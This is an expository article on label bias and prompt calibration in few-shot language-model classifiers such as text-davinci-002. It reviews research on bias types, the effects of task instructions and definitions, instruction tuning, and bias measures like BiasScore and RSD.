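# Task instructions, instruction tuning and prompt calibration in few-shot classifiers such as text-davinci-002

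## Few-shot classification, label bias and text-davinci-002

A few-shot classifier is a language model that assigns a text to a class after reading a few labelled examples in its prompt, the text it is given to continue. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a user writes a prompt containing two or three labelled reviews and a new review, then checks which label the model rates as the more probable next word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made the method popular because users could create a new classifier by writing a prompt, without first collecting thousands of labelled texts.

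Few-shot classifiers are known to favour some answers regardless of the input text, and small changes to the prompt can shift this bias. Prompt calibration methods estimate the bias and remove it from the scores. Researchers first developed these methods on models like GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. Users now mostly work with models further trained to follow instructions, and they usually include written task instructions in the prompt. It is less clear whether calibration still helps under these conditions. An early test, from 2023, used text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn.

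### From a prompt to a label

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are the labelled examples. The third contains the review to classify and ends where its label would go. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens. The classifier compares only the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". These are the label names, the words that stand for the classes in the prompt.

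Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, write the rule in general form. Let x be the input text, C the rest of the prompt, and L the set of label names. Then

**predicted label = the y in L with the highest P(y | x, C)**

where P(y | x, C) is the probability that the model gives to the label name y as the continuation of the prompt. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over words that are not labels at all. The classifier answers "Positive". If a user wants the two scores to add up to one, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, which leaves the winner unchanged.

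The rule compares label names as words, so a word that the model is generally more likely to produce has an advantage over a rarer one. The score also depends on everything in C, which Zhao and colleagues split into the format, the examples and their order. The format is the template around the texts ("Input:", "Sentiment:"), and it may include a task instruction, a sentence that states what to classify and how. For the prompt above, the instruction could be "Decide whether each film review is Positive or Negative". The prompt works without one because the examples already show the task.

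### Why GPT-3 leaned towards some labels

Label bias is a model's preference for some label names regardless of the input. When Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing." in the prompt above with "N/A", which contains no information about any film, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability. An unbiased classifier would have split the probability evenly between the labels.

A bias of that size matters because it changes with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, about half positive and half negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders on a small version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, little better than tossing a coin, to 93.4%, near the best systems of the time. With only two examples, the model reached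 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

Larger models reduce this variation, though unevenly across tasks. Zhao and colleagues also ran the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on five random sets of examples for each task. With four examples on SST-2, it averaged 93.6% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 59.1% and 10.2 points for the small version. On CB, a harder three-class task in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another, the full GPT-3 averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Testing only on SST-2's film reviews would therefore have made the large model look stable. On some tasks, the variation stayed high even with sixteen examples.

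Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases.

**Majority label bias** is a tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the examples. A prompt with more positive than negative reviews produces too many "Positive" answers, and on a balanced test set the extra ones are errors. This bias also explains why one example can be worse than none. The small GPT-3 model's accuracy on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 topic classes, fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's class. The bias also appears when the model has to produce a fact rather than choose from a fixed list of labels. In that setting, 50.2% of the small model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

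**Recency bias** is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When two positive examples were followed by two negative ones, the model heavily favoured "Negative" even though the labels were balanced. Recency can also outweigh the majority label. In one prompt, three quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model predicted "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. This bias makes the order of examples matter, and it accounts for much of the 54-to-93 swing, since reordering changes nothing else about the examples.

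**Common token bias** comes from the model's training text. The model predicts label names more often if they are common words in that text. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally large, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label names, the correlation between a name's frequency on the web and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. This is a moderate correlation from few data points, and it means that word frequency is associated with about 45% of the variation in how often the model chose each class.

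Part of the remaining bias may come from the texts themselves. Fei and colleagues found that a task's typical vocabulary can push a model towards one label, even when the words come in random order. For example, words typical of tweets in a hate-speech collection can push it towards "hate". They call this domain-label bias. The three biases identified in 2021 do not cover it, because it depends neither on the examples nor on the label names alone.

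These biases can be corrected because they mostly shift the scores without changing their order. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 reviews. Many negative reviews scored above 0.5, so the classifier labelled them positive, but the positive reviews scored higher still. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. The model's scores separated the reviews well, but comparing the probabilities of the label names put the cut-off in the wrong place. However, Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to find the better cut-off, and few-shot users by definition have very little. Calibration methods differ mainly in how they try to find the right correction without that data.

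### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has an older and more common sense in statistics and machine learning, where a classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. This is called confidence calibration here. Zhao and colleagues mean something closer to correcting a kitchen scale that shows 50 grams when it is empty, by reading off the error and subtracting it. They note the difference themselves. In what follows, "calibration" alone means correcting label scores for label bias.

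A classifier can have accurate confidence without being free of label bias, and vice versa. If 60% of the reviews in a collection are positive, a classifier that answers "Positive, 60%" to every one has exactly the right confidence, but it always picks the same label and is useless because its answers don't depend on the review's content. On a balanced collection, a classifier that picks each label half the time, is always 99% confident, and is right in 80% of cases has no overall lean toward either label, but its confidence is 19 percentage points too high.

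Overconfidence and label bias also have different remedies. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence, divides all the model's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. The same label still has the highest score, so accuracy cannot change. Correcting for label bias adjusts each label differently and is meant to change which label wins, so it can raise or lower accuracy.

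### What text-davinci-002 was

All the figures so far come from base models, which are trained only to predict text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out that GPT-3 learnt to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing the task a user asks for. A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation may be another instruction. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, its own series of instruction-tuned models, OpenAI reported that this took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training, and suggested that it mostly brings out abilities the base model already had.

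Developers can train a model to follow instructions in more than one way. In supervised fine-tuning, they take a prompt with a good answer and adjust the model's weights to make each word of that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's announcement was about reinforcement learning, but OpenAI noted in a footnote that the InstructGPT models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". Many readers still assumed that all of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

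Two months later, on 15 March 2022 (dated from a forum post of the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*), OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and presented it as the latest version of GPT-3. OpenAI later listed it in a model index for researchers, and a Microsoft moderator copied out the index's description of the model's origins in a reply to Machida (2023), *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* According to the index, text-davinci-002 belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and was based on code-davinci-002, a code-completion model.

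*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the index's entry on how text-davinci-002 was trained. OpenAI used a supervised fine-tuning method called FeedME, training the model on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Scale AI, which had supplied OpenAI with human feedback, makes the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* However, text-davinci-002 would still have learnt to imitate the results of reinforcement learning if some of the models that wrote the top-rated answers had been trained with it.

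text-davinci-002 differs from "davinci", the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, in more than its instruction tuning. It started from a different base model, which had been trained on a good deal of code. It was also trained on newer text, with additional data from as late as June 2021, according to a reply on OpenAI's behalf in the forum thread under *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*. The reply did not address the user's question about whether the model still had 175 billion parameters. Any difference in behavior between davinci and text-davinci-002 may therefore come from the instruction tuning or from any of these other changes. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 would have been a cleaner test of the tuning's effect.

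As a few-shot classifier, text-davinci-002 was good. Scale AI had it sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral with four examples in the prompt, and it got 91.6% right, against 87.2% for text-davinci-003. I would not read much into a gap of eleven reviews. Without examples the order reversed, and text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher. On this small test, at least, text-davinci-002 still depended heavily on its examples, which can introduce majority label bias and recency bias.

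Nobody can now repeat these tests on the original text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 6 July 2023 that it would retire davinci and text-davinci-002, and shut them down on 4 January 2024. Customers who already ran text-davinci-002 on Microsoft's cloud had until 5 July 2024, by the schedule in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. The recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is a poor substitute for research because OpenAI trained it in a similar way to text-davinci-003. The names are also easy to confuse, because Scale AI shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", which OpenAI later used for an unrelated replacement for its base models.

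| Model | Kind | Further training | OpenAI's shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | base model, the original GPT-3 | none | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction-tuned, from code-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning | 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction-tuned | reinforcement learning | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | instruction-tuned | similar to text-davinci-003 | 28 September 2026 |
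| davinci-002 | base model, replacement for davinci | none | 28 September 2026 |

### The practical question

Label bias can persist even with a written instruction and an instruction-tuned model, which someone building a classifier today will probably use. There is a fair case that calibration adds little in this setting, because the instruction names the task and the permitted labels, so the model depends less on inferring both from a handful of examples, and tuning has trained it to answer such requests correctly. But supervised fine-tuning makes good answers more probable one word at a time, without penalising a general lean towards one label name. The examples also still come in some order, and some label names are still more common words than others.

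Fei and colleagues tried two forms of calibration on text-davinci-002 with an instruction in the prompt. One lowered the model's score and the other raised it. These first results left open whether calibration is still worth applying when the prompt has an instruction and the model has been trained to follow instructions, and if so, which kind.

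## Writing the task instruction

Whether a prompt with an instruction needs calibration depends partly on what the instruction changes. In a prompt that already contains labelled examples, an instruction can specify the permitted label names, the answer format and the boundary of a class. The examples usually show the names and format already, but a few examples can rarely show where a class ends.

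A prompt might contain two tweets that insult women, labelled "hate", and two about football, labelled "neutral". If the next tweet insults people on welfare, its label is unclear, because the examples fit a rule about women only, a rule about any social group and a rule about insults in general, and these rules don't all give the same answer. Hate speech datasets also differ in which groups they cover. A shared research task from 2019 covered hate against immigrants and women on Twitter, while one definition tested by Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* lists race, religion, disability, social status and several other characteristics. They collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and identified 14 elements that a definition may include, such as exceptions or a mention of coded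 language.

An instruction can define the boundary between two labels in one sentence: "Label a tweet 'hate' if it attacks immigrants or women as a group, and 'neutral' otherwise." However, a model may not apply that definition.

### What the examples already convey

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that this made surprisingly little difference. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets with 16 examples per prompt. They ran each model both in the usual way, scoring the labels given the text, and in reverse, scoring the text given each label. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification.

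Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the label names with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points for models used in the usual way. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, were hardly better than no examples. On this evidence, the examples mainly show which labels exist, what the texts look like and how the prompt is laid out. The link between an insult and the word "hate" comes from the model's earlier training. Min and colleagues expected instructions to play largely the same role as examples. If so, an instruction would mostly repeat what the examples already show.

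These averages can mislead, though, because three of the models, used in the usual way, barely beat guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. GPT-J, an open model and one of the three, still lost nearly 10 points on a smaller set of tasks when every label was wrong.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, looks at datasets one by one. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. On hate speech from a white supremacist forum, it fell by about 0.8 points, and GPT-J did as much as 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

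Majority label bias probably explains some of that gap. The forum collection is unbalanced, so reversing the labels also reverses which one is more common in the prompt. If nine in ten posts were harmless, a model that only repeated the most common label would fall from 90% accuracy to 10% when the labels were reversed, without learning anything from how texts and labels were paired. When the researchers put equal numbers of each label in the prompt, the effect on unbalanced datasets shrank to about 0.2 points for GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, and 0.3 for GPT-J. Correct labels therefore matter, though less than the largest reported effect suggests. A more detailed task description made accuracy less dependent on the labels without reducing accuracy, which fits the idea that instructions and example labels carry overlapping information. The calibration method of Zhao and colleagues also reduced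 this dependence.

Instruction tuning makes models rely even more on the ordinary meanings of label names. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that large models could learn a reversed rule when the labels in the examples were reversed. Instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models could not do much better than guessing with reversed labels on any dataset tested. A few examples are therefore unlikely to teach such a model an unusually narrow meaning of "hate".

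### Testing instructions against bad ones and none

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether misleading instructions make models less accurate, as they would if models used instructions the way people do. They wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one statement follows from another. Some asked this properly, while others asked a different question, such as whether the text was about sport, or inserted an irrelevant remark, such as one about making fish stock. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well with the misleading and irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. Only templates with no added text were clearly worse, with accuracy below 50%. However, these templates also had nothing to separate the two statements, so their lower accuracy is weak evidence that instructions help.

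The instruction-tuned model T0++ was more sensitive to the template's meaning. Without examples, it did significantly better with proper templates than with any other kind. But it scored 78% with a template about whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper templates.

The choice of label words mattered much more than the template. When Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a small language model, on 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22 points. Because this training changed ALBERT's weights, it was not a few-shot classifier in the sense used here. Of their results with examples, only those for GPT-3 come from such a classifier, and the main GPT-3 results cover a single two-class task.

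Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *InstructEval*, made a broader comparison, with 13 base models of 1.1 to 20 billion parameters and nine tasks, five of them classification. They compared seven ways of choosing an instruction. These included leaving it out, using a generic one such as "Complete the following task:", and taking a task-specific one from a curated public collection. Because accuracy varied much more between models and tasks than between instructions, they measured each method against the average of all the methods:

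**relative gain = 100 × (accuracy − mean accuracy of all methods) / mean accuracy of all methods**

They calculated this for each model and task, then averaged it over the models. If the mean accuracy is 60%, a gain of 5 is therefore 3 percentage points.

| Task | No examples: no instruction | No examples: generic | No examples: curated | With examples: no instruction | With examples: generic | With examples: curated |
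|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 2.26 | 3.55 | 5.81 | 4.09 | 5.16 | 0.83 |
| Does a statement follow? (ANLI) | 1.07 | −0.39 | 1.38 | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 2.48 | 0.03 | −0.65 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.79 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −3.52 | 1.69 | 4.34 | −0.80 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Emotion in tweets | −5.30 | 2.39 | 5.13 | 5.89 | 4.84 | −4.39 |

Without examples, the curated instructions did best of the three on four of the five tasks. With examples, they lost most of this advantage, and on tweets they did about 10% worse than having no instruction. Ajith and colleagues suggest that an instruction a model cannot interpret adds noise. In the larger models, the choice of instruction mattered less once there were examples. The gap between the best and worst methods in classification was 2.9 for models with at least six billion parameters and 7.2 for smaller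 ones.

Instructions did not reliably make the classifiers more stable either. With the curated instructions, the standard deviation of accuracy across example orders fell from 5.5 to 4.3 points on the tweets but rose from 4.1 to 4.7 on film reviews. However, these were all base models, and instruction-tuned models might gain more from an instruction.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, provide a test on instruction-tuned models. They used three political collections: sentences from party manifestos, news of protests, and reports of political violence in Pakistan. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving the label that get it). They averaged it over the classes, weighted by class size. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, where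 "definitions" means the collection's codebook, its written rules for human annotators:

| Prompt contains | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Definitions | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Examples | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

The results are similar to those for the base models. Definitions helped on two of the three tasks when the prompt had no examples, but added nothing useful when it included them. They also did not help the smaller Mistral-7B when the prompt already had examples.

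However, these examples were unusually informative. For each text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar texts from thousands of labelled ones. On manifestos and violence, giving each text the most common label among its retrieved texts achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement. Randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all twelve comparisons. Someone with only a few labelled texts cannot retrieve close matches, so a definition may well help them more than the table suggests.

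### How much wording changes the answers

Instructions that mean the same thing can produce different labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could be chance. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports that minor changes to the prompt could greatly alter how often ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B assigned each label on tasks including toxicity and sentiment.

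A change in wording may affect some classes far more than others. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), a model answered a separate yes/no question about each possible topic of a Reuters news article. Asking whether the topic was the article's "main topic", instead of whether the article "expressed" it, raised micro-F1 from 60.6 to 80.5. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common topics dominate it. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, rose only from 67.2 to 68.8, so most of the improvement must have come from the common topics. The diffusion model fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GPT-style classifiers.

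Typical effects are smaller. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 64 prompt variants, with and without components such as a role, a definition and classification rules. Explicit classification rules were associated with the largest increase in agreement with human annotators, about 0.031. The increase was about 0.016 for standardised label wording and about 0.013 for a role instruction. These averages can be small even when the effects on particular tasks are large, because a phrase that helps on one task can hurt on another.

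Much of this evidence comes from prompts without examples. Ajith and colleagues found that the choice of instruction usually mattered less when the prompt included examples, so a few-shot classifier should be somewhat less sensitive to that choice. It is hard to tell from these studies how much less sensitive current instruction-tuned models are.

### Choosing what to include

A bare command such as "Classify each tweet as hate or neutral" relies on the ordinary meanings of the labels, so adding a definition is most useful when the intended meaning differs. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) gives an example from a project that sorts US congressional bills into policy topics. The project's codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often chose health, so the researchers added a note to the prompt. Across their experiments, the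 first small addition of context improved accuracy the most, and further additions sometimes lowered it. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) found that definitions helped more in specialised tasks than in general ones.

For hate speech, whether adding a definition to the instruction helps depends heavily on the model. Melis and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models without examples. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences designed to expose particular errors, Llama-3-8B scored a macro-F1 of 84.8 with no definition, 80.1 with the best definition the researchers wrote, and 76.7 with HateCheck's own. They suspect that Llama-3 had seen HateCheck in training, which would favour the instruction without a definition. But Llama-3 also did best without a definition on real social media posts. Flan-T5 improved from 72.2 to 76.3 on HateCheck with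 a definition. Mistral-7B improved from 78.6 to 81.7, but only with a longer definition that covered the groups attacked, the possible consequences and implicit hate.

Adding a list of characteristics such as race and religion to the best basic definition changed macro-F1 by less than 1.4 points for every model and dataset. All three datasets define hate broadly, so the list mostly repeated what the definition already implied. Naming the groups could still matter in a narrower task. If "hate" covered only attacks on immigrants and women, the model would have to avoid labeling as hate some texts that it would normally flag.

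A definition alone may not be enough to do this. Mishra and colleagues attached definitions to the wrong label names, so that following the instruction meant ignoring what the names usually mean. Llama-3.3-70B gave the answer required by the new definitions in at most 24.5% of cases, and the original answer in 45% to 57%. This is a harsher test than narrowing a class, but it suggests that label names strongly influence the model. Matching examples helped a great deal, raising Mistral-7B's F1 under the new definitions to between 0.49 and 0.70, from about 0.02 when the examples contradicted them. A user with an unusual definition should therefore include some examples close to the boundary and label them according to the definition.

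**Naming the labels.** In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) recommend listing the options as multiple choice, so that the answer is a single letter. A list is most useful when there are more classes than examples, since some labels would otherwise never appear in the prompt. It also matters when a program reads the model's written answer instead of comparing label probabilities. In one of Mishra and colleagues' tests with 49 labels, 43.5% of Gemma-7B's answers matched no permitted label.

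With two classes and an example of each, a list of the classes adds little and can do harm. Webson and Pavlick found that adding a hint such as "True or false?" often lowered performance. The order of the list may also matter. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that models' choices between two answers often depended on which came first. Running the classifier with the list in both orders is an easy way to check for this.

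**Stating class frequencies.** A user who expects 20% of tweets to be hateful could say so in the instruction, but the model may give this figure the wrong weight. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them in some prompts that 20% of the texts came from an AI and in others that 80% did. The evidence in the text is the same in both cases, so an ideal judge would change its answer only by the change in the stated odds. These go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or about 2.77. The log-odds of base models rose by less than this, and those of most models with further training as assistants rose by more.

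If a text gives no clue either way and the prompt says that 80% of texts are by AI, the probability of "AI" should be 80%, which is a log-odds of 1.39. A model that overreacts by half would reach a log-odds of 2.08, or about 89%. The models were poor at recognising AI texts, so the size of the error may differ in easier tasks, but there is little reason to trust them to adjust for a stated frequency correctly. Frequencies are also unsuitable for a prompt that will be calibrated, because calibration measures how much the whole prompt favours each label and would treat the intended shift as bias. It is usually safer to leave them out.

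### Recognising a bad instruction

The most visible symptom is that the model assigns most texts to one class. One can check for this without labelled data by running the same few hundred texts with and without the instruction and counting how often each label appears. If "hate" rises from 35% to 80% of the answers, the instruction has changed the labels of far more than a few borderline tweets. However, a plausible distribution of labels can still contain many errors.

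Accuracy can hide the problem when one class is large. In the collections that Melis and colleagues used, 68% of the texts were hate speech, so a classifier that called every text hateful would be 68% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.81 for hate speech and zero for the rest, giving a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The direction of the errors is also informative. Llama-3 already flagged many harmless texts, and adding a definition made it flag even more of them but miss fewer hateful ones. Mistral-7B tended to miss hate speech instead.

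It then helps to read some of the errors, because a skewed spread of predictions can have different causes. If harmless tweets still get lower "hate" scores than hateful ones, the instruction has mainly added label bias, and calibration may correct it. If certain harmless tweets score as high as real hate speech, moving the cut-off won't separate them. Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the HateCheck sentences that mention hate speech in order to condemn it. Such errors call for a different instruction or better examples. For Mistral-7B, adding a clause that explains what does not count as hate reduced the error rate on misleading but harmless sentences from 34.8% to 23.3%.

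A last check is to paraphrase the instruction two or three times and compare the label counts again. If the counts move by 10 or 20 points, the result depends more on the phrasing than on the definition, and any estimate of label bias applies only to the exact wording used.

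## Measuring label bias in base and instruction-tuned models

Counting how often each label appears in a classifier's output is quick, but it doesn't show where a bias comes from or how far it shifts the model's probabilities. Researchers have developed more exact measures and used them to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuned models generally do better on the classes that base models neglect, but they still have label bias, and by one measure they have more than the base models.

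### Three sources of label bias

Fei and colleagues classify label bias by its source. A bias in the score P(y | x, C) can come from the label name y, the rest of the prompt C, or the kind of text x that the task contains.

- **Vanilla-label bias** is a preference for a label name whatever the prompt. Common token bias belongs here.
- **Context-label bias** comes from the prompt. It includes majority label bias, recency bias and any lean that the template or the task instruction causes.
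- **Domain-label bias** comes from the typical vocabulary of the task's texts. Suppose a model has to decide from medical notes whether patients are "sick" or "healthy". Most medical writing is about ill people, so its ordinary words are associated with "sick", even when they appear in the notes of a healthy patient.

A later paper, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), describes another bias, label length bias, which affects label names of several tokens. The probability of such a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long name tends to score lower than a short one. Scoring only the first token avoids this but can lose the meaning, as when "Abbreviation" becomes "Ab". Fei and colleagues avoided the problem by using one word for every label and writing most labels in lower case, so that the model would not split them.

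### Measuring domain-label bias

To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Fei and colleagues give the model two kinds of meaningless text in place of a real input. One consists of random English words and the other of random words from the task's own texts. Both are as long as the task's average text. The measure is the distance between the two sets of label probabilities:

**domain-label bias = ½ × Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random task words)|**

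The sum over all labels counts each shift twice, once for the label that gains probability and once for the label that loses it, so the formula halves the total. The result lies between 0 and 1.

GPT-J showed no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when given random English words. When given random words from a collection of tweets about immigrants and women, it assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral". If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the domain-label bias is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

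A bias this large can make a classifier useless. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-J had a macro-F1 of 32.8 on these tweets, while a program that always gives the same answer scores 33.3 on a balanced two-class task. Changing the examples made little difference, as the standard deviation over five random sets was 1.2 points.

Across 24 datasets, domain-label bias was largest in detection tasks, such as finding hateful or ironic tweets, and smallest in tasks that involve judging whether one statement follows from another. It was small for film reviews but much larger for financial statements and poems, which are rarer kinds of text. The bias depends on the model by definition, but the datasets with the most bias were largely the same across five base models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on three of the most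 affected tasks.

Label names also affect the bias. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y", the domain-label bias disappeared and GPT-J's uncorrected score rose. But once they corrected for the bias, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results of the three pairs. The meaning of "hate" helps the model recognise hateful tweets, but it also biases the model toward that label for any text with similar vocabulary.

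This measure covers only one source of bias. If GPT-J had assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 for both kinds of random text, its domain-label bias would have been zero, even though it would have labelled nearly everything hateful. Random task words may also carry some real evidence, because slurs are more common in hate-speech collections than in ordinary English. Fei and colleagues suggest a further cause, that test collections often include harmless texts that look hateful.

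### BiasScore and RSD

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, wanted to measure a classifier's whole label bias on real texts, including after calibration. Fei and colleagues' measure is unsuitable after calibration because their calibration method uses the same kind of random text as the measure. Reif and Schwartz chose one measure based on the model's probabilities and another based on its answers.

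**BiasScore** is the distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split. With K labels,

**BiasScore = ½ × Σ |p̂(y) − 1/K|**

where p̂(y) is the average probability of label y on labelled texts set aside for the purpose. Reif and Schwartz used 32 texts per task. They first averaged the probabilities within each true class and then averaged the classes, giving each class equal weight. Without this step, an unbalanced collection would make a good classifier look biased. If 80% of the texts are truly "yes", for example, a perfect classifier gives "yes" an average probability of 0.8. Averaging by class brings this back to 0.5, and the BiasScore is zero.

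**RSD**, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, measures how unevenly the errors fall:

**RSD = √( (1/K) × Σ (accuracy on class i − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy**

Suppose a classifier labels 100 hateful and 100 neutral tweets and gets 90 of the hateful ones and 30 of the neutral ones right. Its overall accuracy is 0.6, and each class is 0.3 away from that, so the RSD is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. It answered "hate" for 160 of the 200 tweets. But if its probabilities for each tweet were close to even, they could still average 0.55 for "hate" and 0.45 for "neutral", which gives a BiasScore of only 0.05. A slight preference for one label can decide most of the answers if it is present in nearly every text.

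A classifier can also have an RSD of zero but a nonzero BiasScore. For example, a classifier might give "hate" a probability of 0.99 on every hateful tweet and 0.41 on every neutral one. All its answers are right, so its RSD is zero, but the average probability of "hate" is 0.70 and the BiasScore is 0.20. On harder texts, the probability of "hate" for neutral tweets could easily exceed 0.5. Reif and Schwartz therefore recommend reporting both measures.

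Because RSD divides by accuracy, a more accurate classifier has a lower RSD even if the gap between its classes stays the same. Class accuracies of 0.5 and 0.3 give an RSD of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.125. The scale also depends on the number of classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1 with two equally sized classes and 2 with five. A model can also have a high RSD without preferring any label name, because one class may be harder than another.

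### Ten models on 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to 279 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. The tasks include 39 on sentiment and 25 on toxic language. The ten models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. Every prompt contained the task's instruction, so the results describe the label bias that remains even with instructions.

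With two examples or none, the Llama-2 models all had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions were around 0.9. Reif and Schwartz conclude that on many tasks the models did well on some classes and consistently failed on others. Going up to eight examples helped a good deal, but adding further examples made little difference. These are the results with eight examples, averaged over five random sets:

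| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.607 | 0.389 | 0.085 |

In all three pairs, the tuned model had a higher F1 and a lower RSD, but also a higher BiasScore. RSD divides the gap between classes by accuracy, so some of its drop comes from the higher accuracy alone. Multiplying RSD by F1, a rough stand-in for accuracy, roughly recovers the gap itself. The result fell by about a quarter in Llama-2 7B, a fifth in Llama-2 13B and a tenth in Mistral. The tuned models therefore treated the classes more evenly, though the improvement is smaller than the drop in RSD.

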